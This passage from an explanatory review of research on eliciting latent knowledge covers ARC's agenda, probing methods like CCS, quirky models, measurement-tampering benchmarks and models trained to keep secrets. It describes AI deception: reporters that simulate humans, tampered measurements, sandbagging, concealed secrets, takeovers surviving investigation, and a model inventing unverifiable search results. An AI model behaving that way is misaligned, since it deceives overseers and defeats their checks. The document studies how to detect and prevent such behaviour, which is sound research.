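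Those results begin with random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a fixed non-linear function to each number. Its algorithm estimates a given network's average output over random inputs without running any input through the network. It describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances and continues with terms that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. It works out each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Adding the covariance in the three-bit circuit was a small case of the same procedure.

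Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and width $n$, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial non-linear functions and requires fairly high accuracy. They also tested the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and a more common non-linear function. It beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

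This is a theorem with a measurement to support it, which the programme didn't have in 2021. But the networks all had random weights, and an untrained network has no latent knowledge to elicit. By late 2025, ARC also had methods for some other random problems, such as estimating how much of space lies on the chosen side of many random planes, and partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

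In the discussion of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), the reply from ARC's side was that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained models, would be "a huge milestone".

### Is ELK still the aim?

In 2025, ARC's website still described its work on explanations as the most promising approach to the broader agenda in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, but ARC spends little time on the step that would solve the SmartVault problem.

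ARC's current plan is to watch a model's training, turn the structure that appears into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to make that estimate small. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has managed to state anomaly detection as a precise conjecture, and the author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, still thinks explanations will help define training losses in terms of the causes of what people observe. He has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

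The form of the answers has changed too. A reporter was supposed to reply in plain language, but ARC expects its explanations to be as unreadable as the networks they explain. The discussion of *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose. No explanation would contain a statement that the program wasn't trying, but an estimator using the explanation would give the program a lower chance of winning those games. Similarly, developers could ask for the probability that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, and expect that probability to rise sharply when the model started a takeover.

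This fails if the takeover is good enough to survive an investigation. In reply, ARC's side concedes that someone will then have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, and not only to the observations, which is the same problem as the perfect screen. ARC has put off the hardest part of ELK because it thinks it needs a theory of explanations first. That is a reasonable order of work, but it has left the original question with little progress.

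### Critics of the agenda

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, in a sequence of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One obstacle is that an explanation has to accept some facts as given and derive others, and it isn't clear who decides which. For example, a language model does well partly because it has learned facts about the world, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and analysing the network won't show why those facts are true.

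In the discussion of the post, the answer ARC hopes for is that gradient descent could make such trade-offs for explanations, as it already does when it trains the model, if researchers could write down the right loss. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds a principle for dividing the work. Developers may learn about the world from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to fool them, but they shouldn't trust samples of the model's behaviour, because training has optimised the model to look good. This division is sensible, but it doesn't supply the loss function, and the objection stands until someone does.

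A researcher at ARC replied that Matolcsi had described the plan and the usual objections well, but that the best case for the work didn't depend on that plan. The researcher argued that if ARC could develop a theory of heuristic arguments far enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks, the theory would very probably be useful for something. This argument makes the agenda harder to refute, but also ties it less closely to ELK.

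Another critic, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, doubts that a network's computation contains the information needed for alignment. The critic argues that whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the context and the consequences, so even a complete explanation of the network wouldn't show which of its features matter. This is a serious problem for deciding what to align an AI *to*, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the most neglected part of the agenda. It is a much weaker objection to narrow elicitation.

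### The forecasts of 2021

Early forecasts were for significant progress by the end of 2022, with a 25% chance of major progress within a year and perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

By the end of 2022, ARC had a longer list of strategies and counterexamples, and it had switched from searching for an honest reporter to searching for explanations. Whether that was significant progress depends on how valuable the new question is, which is still hard to say four years later. It was clearly not major progress on ELK as originally stated, because no training strategy had survived the game. This doesn't show that the 25% forecast was bad, since an event with that probability should fail to happen three times in four. Nobody can score the 50% forecast yet, because there is neither a worst-case solution nor an argument that none is possible. Few people have worked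 on this. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside survey, estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time staff.

Christiano's current forecast is about a different goal. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious aims, which include automatically finding explanations of trained models, before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them for neural networks is practical. If the approach fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

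## What have experiments on latent knowledge found?

In most experiments on latent knowledge, a language model's activations contain the right answer to a question, but something leads the model to output a different one. Researchers test whether a method can recover the right answer. These methods often work, but changing the prompt, layer or random seed can make the same method recover something else, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt.

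### Finding true statements without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked whether a probe could identify correct answers from a model's activations without being told which answers were correct. Such a probe wouldn't learn human labellers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own version as an empirical one that researchers could make progress on with current models.

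Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question $q_i$ into two texts, $x_i^+$, which answers "yes", and $x_i^-$, which answers "no".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word.
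4. Train a linear probe $p$, which turns an activation into a probability that the text is true, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the smaller probability. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. The correct answer doesn't appear in either term. Swapping the two probabilities also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't distinguish the true group of statements from the false one. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions.

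The experiments used six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or choosing the more likely end of a story. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. These averages leave out one model that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

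In a test more relevant to ELK, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping the model would imitate the errors. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA knew more than it output, but it may have done worse only because the prompt was unusual, since correctly answered questions had much the same effect as wrongly answered ones. The prompt also didn't mislead most of the other models.

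A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking knowledge. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, its minimum. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. Training might never find it, and a linear probe might not be able to express it.

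Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the probes find in practice. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. CCS and two other unsupervised methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it was added. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

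The next experiment replaced the random word with a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text, but earlier examples in the prompt showed that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and the rest gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

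Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have similar problems. A model that predicts text needs to represent what various people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge, so adding more consistency conditions may not distinguish them from knowledge. They caution, however, that the probe that seemed to report Alice's explicit opinion might only have detected whether the word she used matched the word at the end of the prompt.

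The consistency condition may contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy, almost as much as CCS, by using the direction in which the paired activations differed most as the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, which is the "yes" or "no" at the end, and that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

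### From easy questions to hard ones

The baseline strategy in ELK uses labels only for scenes that people understand. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested something similar by training models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 23 + 45 = 78 is true and that 23 + 45 = 68 is false. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets.

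The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and then applies it to the hardest quarter with Bob's name. The probe never sees a Bob prompt in training. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and a probe trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's. Mallen and colleagues report how much of this gap a method recovers:

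$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53}.$$

| Probe | Training questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on "yes" and "no" versions of each question | Alice, easy, labelled | 75% |
| Logistic regression on one version | Alice, easy, labelled | 68% |
| CCS | Alice, easy, unlabelled | 54% |
| CCS | All, unlabelled | 15% |

The best probe scored 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the gap. CCS did much worse when it trained on every question, which is disappointing because the main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

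When Alice's name is in the prompt, the model outputs the right answer, so a probe could fit the training data by detecting either the right answer or the upcoming output. When Bob's name appeared, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, but those in later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on questions like those in training. This resembles ARC's proposed penalty on late variables, since both favour information from earlier in the computation, before the model works out what people will see. The result gives that idea some support, although preparing a wrong answer is different from predicting what a camera will show.

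They also tried to detect Bob's questions as anomalies. They fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question lay from it. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. The different name alone could have produced this result, but the scores were lower on the datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently as Bob, which suggests that the name wasn't the whole explanation.

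The quirky models are in some ways an easy case, because most of them were trained to make errors with a light fine-tuning method that changes few parameters. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters instead, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. On one model, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the average share across all the methods from 63% to 41%.

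Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built something much closer to the SmartVault. One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "vault" is a list that initially contains a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, after the protector has changed the vault so that the other two measurements always look right.

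A code model first learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a classifier that detects whether the diamond is really there. They use 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all three measurements show a diamond that is gone. A classifier that only checks whether all three measurements look good would be right on every trusted program but would miss these cases, which are the ones it needs to catch.

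The task is easy for the model when it is trained on the true labels, so it is clearly capable of it. Without those labels for the untrusted programs, Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance. That leaves a gap between what a model could report and what researchers could get it to report. However, the researchers, rather than an AI, came up with the tampering tricks, and a programmer can understand each one.

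### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied the effect of errors in training labels. A weak model labeled the training data, a stronger model trained on those labels, and the researchers compared the stronger model's answers with the truth. If the stronger model copies the weak model's errors, it has learned to predict the weak model, much as a human simulator predicts a human. If it is more accurate than the weak model, it must have drawn on something it already knew.

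The students corrected some of the errors but not all, according to the summary in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). They did better when first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. One explanation is that this training made the right concept more prominent in the student, so that the concept fit the labels more simply than the teacher's mistakes did. On this view, the dangerous errors are systematic ones with a simple pattern, such as always agreeing with the user, much as Christiano and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds.

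A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error. It concludes that the weak teacher must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student shouldn't train so long that it starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. The SmartVault's owners would struggle to know when to stop training, because they have no correct labels for the hard scenes and so can't see when the reporter starts getting worse.

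Harris and colleagues tried to deal with the systematic errors by describing the evaluator in the training prompt. The model learns how its answers should change with the evaluator's quality, and at test time the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They present this as a way to use the model's latent knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want.

In one of their two small experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting one. During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated how easily swayed the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% when it was trained without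 descriptions of the evaluator.

The average obscures differences between runs that varied only in their random seed. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, but in the other three it remained about as willing to agree with the user as before training. The training conditions were also more favorable than they would be in ELK. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it, so the model had already been rewarded for honesty under the stricter evaluators, but nobody can provide such rewards for scenes that fool every evaluator.

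The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles. When training included descriptions of the slant and testing used an "unbiased" label, the model treated opposing sides evenly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without descriptions. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method offset only part of the drop. The scores came from an AI judge in the same family as the model that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat them as only a rough indication.

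ARC's breaker would have a counterexample to this method even if every run had worked. A reporter told about a perfect evaluator might simulate the most careful human it can, and that human would still miss any trick that depends on physics no human knows.

### Models that keep a secret

In more recent experiments, researchers train a model to hide something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a word game in which each copy gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints.

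The researchers gave most methods ten attempts per model and counted the models whose secret they recovered at least once. Asking directly never worked. Controlling how the model's reply began worked on 70% of the models when they had already played a few turns of the game. Two other methods read the activations. One applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which produces a ranking of words. The secret ranked first for 35% of the models and in the top five for 75%. The other method splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and did somewhat worse.

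Giving the hints to another language model and letting it guess the secret worked best, succeeding for 95% of the models. The secret was therefore hardly latent, since anyone good at the game could work it out from the outputs. Cywiński and colleagues say this approach probably wouldn't work on a model hiding an objective.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this problem later that year in a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They added models that follow a hidden instruction and models that act as though they know the user's gender but deny knowing it. The auditor was a smaller model that knew what kind of secret to look for. When the prompts asked for the secret outright, the best techniques again controlled how a piece of text began, and with them the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the two new kinds of model. Methods that read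 the activations also helped, but less.

Reading a model's activations can reveal its knowledge only if the activations contain that knowledge at the time. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and in many of the replies in this study the activations contained little trace of it. Burns and colleagues similarly warned that their method needs a model that is actively evaluating whether the statement is true. This is less of a problem for a predictor that has to forecast a tampered camera feed.

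Cywiński and colleagues also found a flaw in their own earlier draft. They had trained some models on little besides the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations and made the methods that read them look unrealistically good. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. A model that researchers have just taught a secret may therefore be easier to read than one that acquired its knowledge in ordinary training.

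The successful experiments show that developers can sometimes overcome a trained refusal. But ELK isn't mainly about refusal, because a human simulator has never learned to conceal anything.

Other researchers have built systems that more closely resemble ARC's reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. The paper's own method instead trains a second persona inside the model, so that the persona has direct access to the model's internal states when it reports. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. Both designs still face the generalisation problem if the decoder or persona can learn only from examples that people can label.

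*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) claims much stronger results on three benchmarks, one of which uses quirky models. The method looks for features that are more active when the prompt contains the correct answer than when it contains a wrong one. It keeps those that, when amplified, make the correct answer more probable. It then amplifies them and records the model's answer. The paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS.

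Their algorithm takes the correct answer to each question as an input, pushes the model towards that answer, and counts a success when the model gives it. To use it, the SmartVault's owners would already have to know whether the diamond was there. A useful control would be to feed in a wrong answer as if it were correct and see how often the model gives that answer instead.

The headline averages are also unreliable, because they don't match the six results in the main table, which average 83.4% for MechELK and 74.0% for CCS. Park and colleagues also credit ELK and CCS to Mallen and colleagues, who introduced neither. Park and colleagues' results aren't good evidence that anyone can recover an answer they don't already have.

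### Does the human simulator appear in practice?

The experiments support fairly well ARC's claim that the same training data can lead to very different reporters. Probes trained with the same data and loss split almost evenly between Alice's answers and the correct ones, and the runs on one-digit addition split six to three. These differences came from random seeds rather than constructed worst cases.

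There is also some evidence that models contain the ingredients of a human simulator. The experiments with Alice suggest that a character's opinion can be more prominent in the activations than the truth, and the failure of some lie detectors when a model plays a character supports this. But the prompts in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments were designed to make Alice's opinion stand out, and the probes were trained without labels. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of those experiments. This is only weakly encouraging for ELK, because in the experiment where Alice's explicit opinions were random, the labels penalised any probe that followed her. In the SmartVault, the human's opinion and the label always match, so the labels would not penalise a probe that followed the human.

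The quirky models are a better test of the baseline strategy, since the correct answer and the model's output match throughout the training data. The probes mostly generalised honestly, at least in the middle layers. This is the best evidence that a simple approach might work in practice, and a reason not to assume that training will favour the dishonest reporter by default.

This is only a partial test because the probes were linear. A linear probe can only pick up a direction that the network already computes, so it can become a human simulator only if one of those directions represents what a human would think. ARC's reporter would be a larger network with enough capacity to build its own model of a human. In the Python vault, training is more likely to produce the dishonest classifier because the starting model has already learned to predict the measurements, and the researchers' techniques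 fell short of the best possible performance there.

These experiments produced simpler versions of the human simulator, which follow an opinion stated in the prompt, the model's own output or the user's suggestion. None produced the full human simulator that ARC describes. The results make the worry about it more credible but don't show how often it would arise.

### Why the experimenter has to know the answer

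Researchers can check whether a method recovers the truth only if they know the truth themselves. Mallen and colleagues point out that this makes experiments impractical in areas where human experts actually struggle. Every testbed therefore uses questions that the experimenter can answer, and hides the answers from the method.

| Testbed | How the experimenter knows the answer | What competes with it |
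|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | Existing labels for the reviews | Alice's opinion |
| Quirky models | Arithmetic and reference data | Bob's errors |
| Python vault | Checking the list for a diamond | Three measurements |
| Secret-keeping models | The researchers chose the secret | A trained denial |
| One-digit addition | Arithmetic | The user's answer |

A common design, called sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than experts. The method being tested gets help only from the less capable group, and the experts then check its answers. This imitates the situation of an overseer who knows less than the model, but it can't imitate one where nobody knows as much as the model, which is where Christiano and colleagues expect the worst problems.

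It may be possible to get around this for some superhuman knowledge. A model might predict an experimental result that no scientist can foresee, and people could check the reporter's answer after running the experiment. But the question would still have to be about something people can recognise when they see it.

Unfamiliar concepts are harder to test. In all of these testbeds, the answer is simple in human terms, such as a word, a sum or an object in a list, and a single direction in the activations is often enough to find it. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations has only 4,097 parameters. ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty requires a translation longer than a complete model of how a human thinks. The translations in these experiments are far shorter, so the experiments' successes are compatible with ARC's argument.

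Researchers could build a toy version with the Game of Life by training a predictor on individual cells and letting the labellers see only the counts. Because they would have chosen both sets of concepts, they would know the correct translation in advance. They could then test whether training finds a long translation, but not whether a real network's concepts have any translation into human ones.

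Another problem is that most of these experiments compare answers with the known correct ones, so they count a model's honest report of a mistaken belief as an error. Researchers can reduce this problem by first checking that the model has the knowledge. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the correct answers to see how much of this knowledge the activations contained, and Cywiński and colleagues gave their models tasks that they could do well only by using the secret. But Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

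Mallen and colleagues found that their probes recovered more of the gap as the models became more capable. This is encouraging, but they tested only models of up to 12 billion parameters, on questions that people can answer. ARC's argument concerns models whose concepts have moved away from human ones, and improvement before that point is weak evidence about what happens after it.

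## How does this work differ from an empirical machine-learning safety project?

Researchers can study the same proposal on paper or in the laboratory. One such proposal penalizes the reporter for the computation time it uses to answer, in the hope that looking up what the predictor has already inferred is quicker than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample but thought the idea might still be rescued, so there is still something to test by experiment.

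### The penalty on paper

The penalty is three lines of pseudocode that note the time, run the reporter and return how long it took. To win, the breaker has to describe a case where the human simulator is faster than the direct translator. The table uses invented numbers to show what this depends on. In this example, the direct translator has to look at one in every million of the predictor's variables. The table compares the number of steps it takes with the number taken by two versions of the human simulator, one that always needs a billion steps and one that needs more steps as the predictor grows.

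| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator, fixed effort | Human simulator, growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^7$ | $10^9$ | $10^8$ |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^9$ | $10^9$ | $10^{10}$ |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^9$ | $10^{12}$ |

If the effort is fixed, the human simulator becomes faster than the direct translator once the predictor has more than $10^{15}$ variables, and the breaker can always ask for a bigger predictor. If the effort grows in proportion to the predictor, the direct translator stays ten times faster at every size. The outcome of the round depends on whether the training questions require more effort from the human simulator as the predictor grows, a question Christiano and colleagues left open.

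The players can make this argument without data, a computer, or a decision about the reporter's network architecture. They learn that the penalty is not guaranteed to work and which quantity an experimenter should measure.

### The same penalty in the laboratory

An experimenter needs a model with knowledge that its supervisors can't check but graders can. Christiano had described such a setup earlier in 2021, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. His example is a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text from data with few translations. The experimenter trains it to answer questions in English about French sentences.

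The questions fall into a few categories, such as grammar, the meanings of words, and tone. The supervisors have a grammar book and a dictionary, so they can check answers about grammar and meaning but not tone. The model clearly uses all three kinds of knowledge, because tone affects which words come next. Bilingual speakers can test whether training the model to report grammar and definitions accurately also makes it report tone accurately. They grade its answers about tone and keep those grades out of the training data.

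To test the time penalty in this setting, the experimenter has to settle several things that the players could ignore:

1. **The reporter must be able to stop early.** An ordinary network does the same amount of computation for every one-word answer, so a penalty on its running time is a constant and training can't reduce it. Christiano and colleagues note that the penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs. In practice they would calculate the time from the network's design instead of using a clock, since gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the parameters would affect it.
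2. **Some training questions must take a bad reporter a lot of computation.** Christiano and colleagues have no recipe for these and would ask highly skilled labellers to invent them case by case.
3. **Answers about tone must at least be plausible.** If someone asks whether a writer is angry or sad, "*en colère* means 'angry'" is obviously the wrong kind of answer. The supervisors can penalise such answers without knowing the right one. Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without this step but was much more hopeful with it, since training would then leave only reporters that tell the truth about tone or bluff convincingly.
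4. **The experimenter must choose a strength for the penalty.** Nobody knows the right strength in advance, so the experimenter would have to try several.

The experiment also needs a baseline, because tone may simply be harder than grammar. Christiano therefore recommends comparing two models on the same category, one trained with answers from that category and one without. The first shows how much the model can report when taught to. To test the time penalty, the experimenter also needs a reporter trained without either tone answers or the penalty.

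A further control is to repeat the training with wrong labels. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* trained models on examples ending in either a true or a false answer, then looked for changes in honesty on unrelated subjects, including topics that the Chinese state censors. Training did change the models' answers, but the change was the same whether the labels were true or false. Without the false labels, training on true answers might have seemed to make the models more honest.

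### How many runs would it take?

In earlier experiments, probes trained on the same data with the same loss sometimes learned different things because they started from different random values. The experimenter therefore has to train many reporters. Testing one reporter on a thousand more questions doesn't help much, because all its answers come from the same training run.

Suppose that 14 out of 20 reporters are honest about tone with the penalty, compared with 10 out of 20 without it. That looks like an improvement of 20 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is

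$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.15,$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50 points. The penalty might have done nothing. With 100 reporters in each group and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 7 and 33 points.

Testing five strengths of the penalty against one unpenalised group would then take 600 training runs. From the argument on paper, the size of the predictor seems to matter most, so a good study would also test several sizes. Three sizes would bring the total to 1,800 runs. A larger effect or a more sensitive measure of honesty would reduce these numbers, and small reporters take little compute to train. The penalty itself is only three lines long, but a project like this still needs engineers and a budget.

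### What could the result show?

A good result would be encouraging, but Christiano had two reservations about the analogy. His biggest concern was that honest answers about French sentences closely resemble text the model has already read, whereas convincing nonsense about them doesn't. This gives honesty an advantage that would disappear for knowledge no human has written about. He suggested moving to a domain without this advantage, for example by training a StarCraft player that has read nothing about the game to explain it. He also worried that "tone" might not be much like "things humans can't know", though he thought it would help to try several ways of dividing the questions between training and testing. One could train on sentences at a young pupil's reading level and test on college-level ones, or train on news and fiction and test on informal conversation.

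A bad result would also be ambiguous, because the reporter might have learned to tell people what they want to hear or might have failed in a more ordinary way. Christiano didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to do the former, and thought ordinary failures would come first. The experimenter could try to distinguish the two by including sentences that would mislead anyone relying only on a dictionary. For example, *C'est du propre!* looks like praise because it contains the word for "clean", but French speakers say it in disgust. If asked how the speaker feels, a reporter that answers "pleased" is making the supervisors' mistake, much like a human simulator, while one that answers "hungry" has merely failed to learn the task.

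The table compares the two versions of the project.

| | On paper | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could training still produce a dishonest reporter? | Does the penalty make these reporters more honest about tone? |
| Evidence | A coherent imagined case | Graded answers from many training runs |
| Feedback | Another player's objection, perhaps within the hour | Results after each round of training and grading |
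| Skills | Inventing cases, spotting inconsistencies, rough calculation | Programming, collecting data, statistics |
| Cost | Researchers' time | Researchers' time, computing, labellers and bilingual graders |
| Output | A counterexample and the condition it depends on | A measured effect, with code and data that others can reuse |
| What it can conclude | The penalty doesn't guarantee honesty | The penalty helped by a certain amount in this testbed |
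| How it can mislead | The case may never arise, or both players may overlook a better one | The testbed may be too easy, or a missing control may hide the real cause |
| Transfer to stronger models | Applies to any model that matches the case | Depends on whether the trend continues |

The last row matters most for ELK. Christiano deliberately proposed only three to five categories, although machine-learning models usually generalise better from a thousand. He thought the real problem would involve only a few big jumps, from questions people can answer quickly, to ones that need careful thought, to ones that only a very thorough analysis gets right, and finally to ones that people never get right. Researchers can test whether models manage the earlier jumps, but they cannot grade the last one experimentally.

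He also answered the objection that bad results don't matter because stronger models will generalise better. The experiment uses knowledge that the model already has and applies to French text, so a failure would show that the model doesn't report what it knows, and greater knowledge might not fix that. This seems right, although a stronger model might also be better at working out what its trainers want. The conceptual argument has a weakness too, because it covers predictors of any size but can't show whether real predictors will resemble the imagined one.

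### Three advantages that ARC claims

Christiano and colleagues argue that their method has significant advantages over empirical research and should therefore have an important place alongside it. They also recommend the builder-breaker game to researchers who mainly run experiments.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" claims that researchers can test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. This is hard to dispute, since even a modest laboratory test of every proposal in ARC's contest would have taken a huge amount of work. But the method is fast partly because it doesn't check whether a strategy would work on most networks.

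The second claim is that aiming for a worst-case solution greatly narrows the search, if there is any way to win the game. A researcher who only wants something that works on current models has an enormous number of tricks to try, and most of them fail immediately in the worst case. But the condition is a big one, because if no worst-case solution exists, the narrower search can at best improve our understanding of why the problem is hard.

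Christiano and colleagues claim that they can work directly on problems that are hard to test because current models are too weak. They are particularly concerned that there might not be much time between when experiments become straightforward and when people urgently need a solution.

### Are the models of 2026 still too weak?

Simple kinds of dishonesty can be studied empirically. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when it knew that the user couldn't check them. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared techniques on a suite of models that make statements they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty worked best. A project like this ranks methods by measured performance, and other researchers can try to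 improve on the best ones.

Empirical projects on honesty need some way to establish what a model believes. In 2026 Anthropic described one that uses scenarios from MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty (stating what you believe) from accuracy (believing what is true). The experimenters first ask the model a question in a neutral setting. Then they put it under pressure, for example by having it play a family's publicist and asking whether a member of the family went to prison. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, something has gone wrong, whether or not the contradiction counts as a lie.

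Asking a model the same question neutrally and then under pressure is a sensible test for a model that changes its answers, but it would miss the human simulator. If nobody can see that the diamond is gone, the human simulator says "it's safe" both times, because both answers come from the same model of what a human would conclude.

The original claim is therefore much weaker for ordinary dishonesty, but not for the central case of ELK. More capable models help with only part of that case. A stronger model may have knowledge and concepts that humans lack, as the experiment requires, but then nobody can fill the role of the bilingual graders.

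The worry about timing also differs between the two kinds of failure. Since at least 2022, researchers have been able to experiment on models whose outputs differ from what their activations contain, so they have had several years to develop methods. It is still unclear whether useful experiments are straightforward for predictors whose concepts can't easily be translated.

### The case for putting experiments first

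The machine-learning researchers who told Christiano and colleagues that theory lacks good feedback have a point, even if objections in the builder-breaker game come quickly. The person raising those objections is likely to share the builder's assumptions, whereas an experiment can surprise everyone involved. For example, it would have been very hard to work out on paper that the probes in one of the experiments with Alice would split almost evenly between her answers and the truth.

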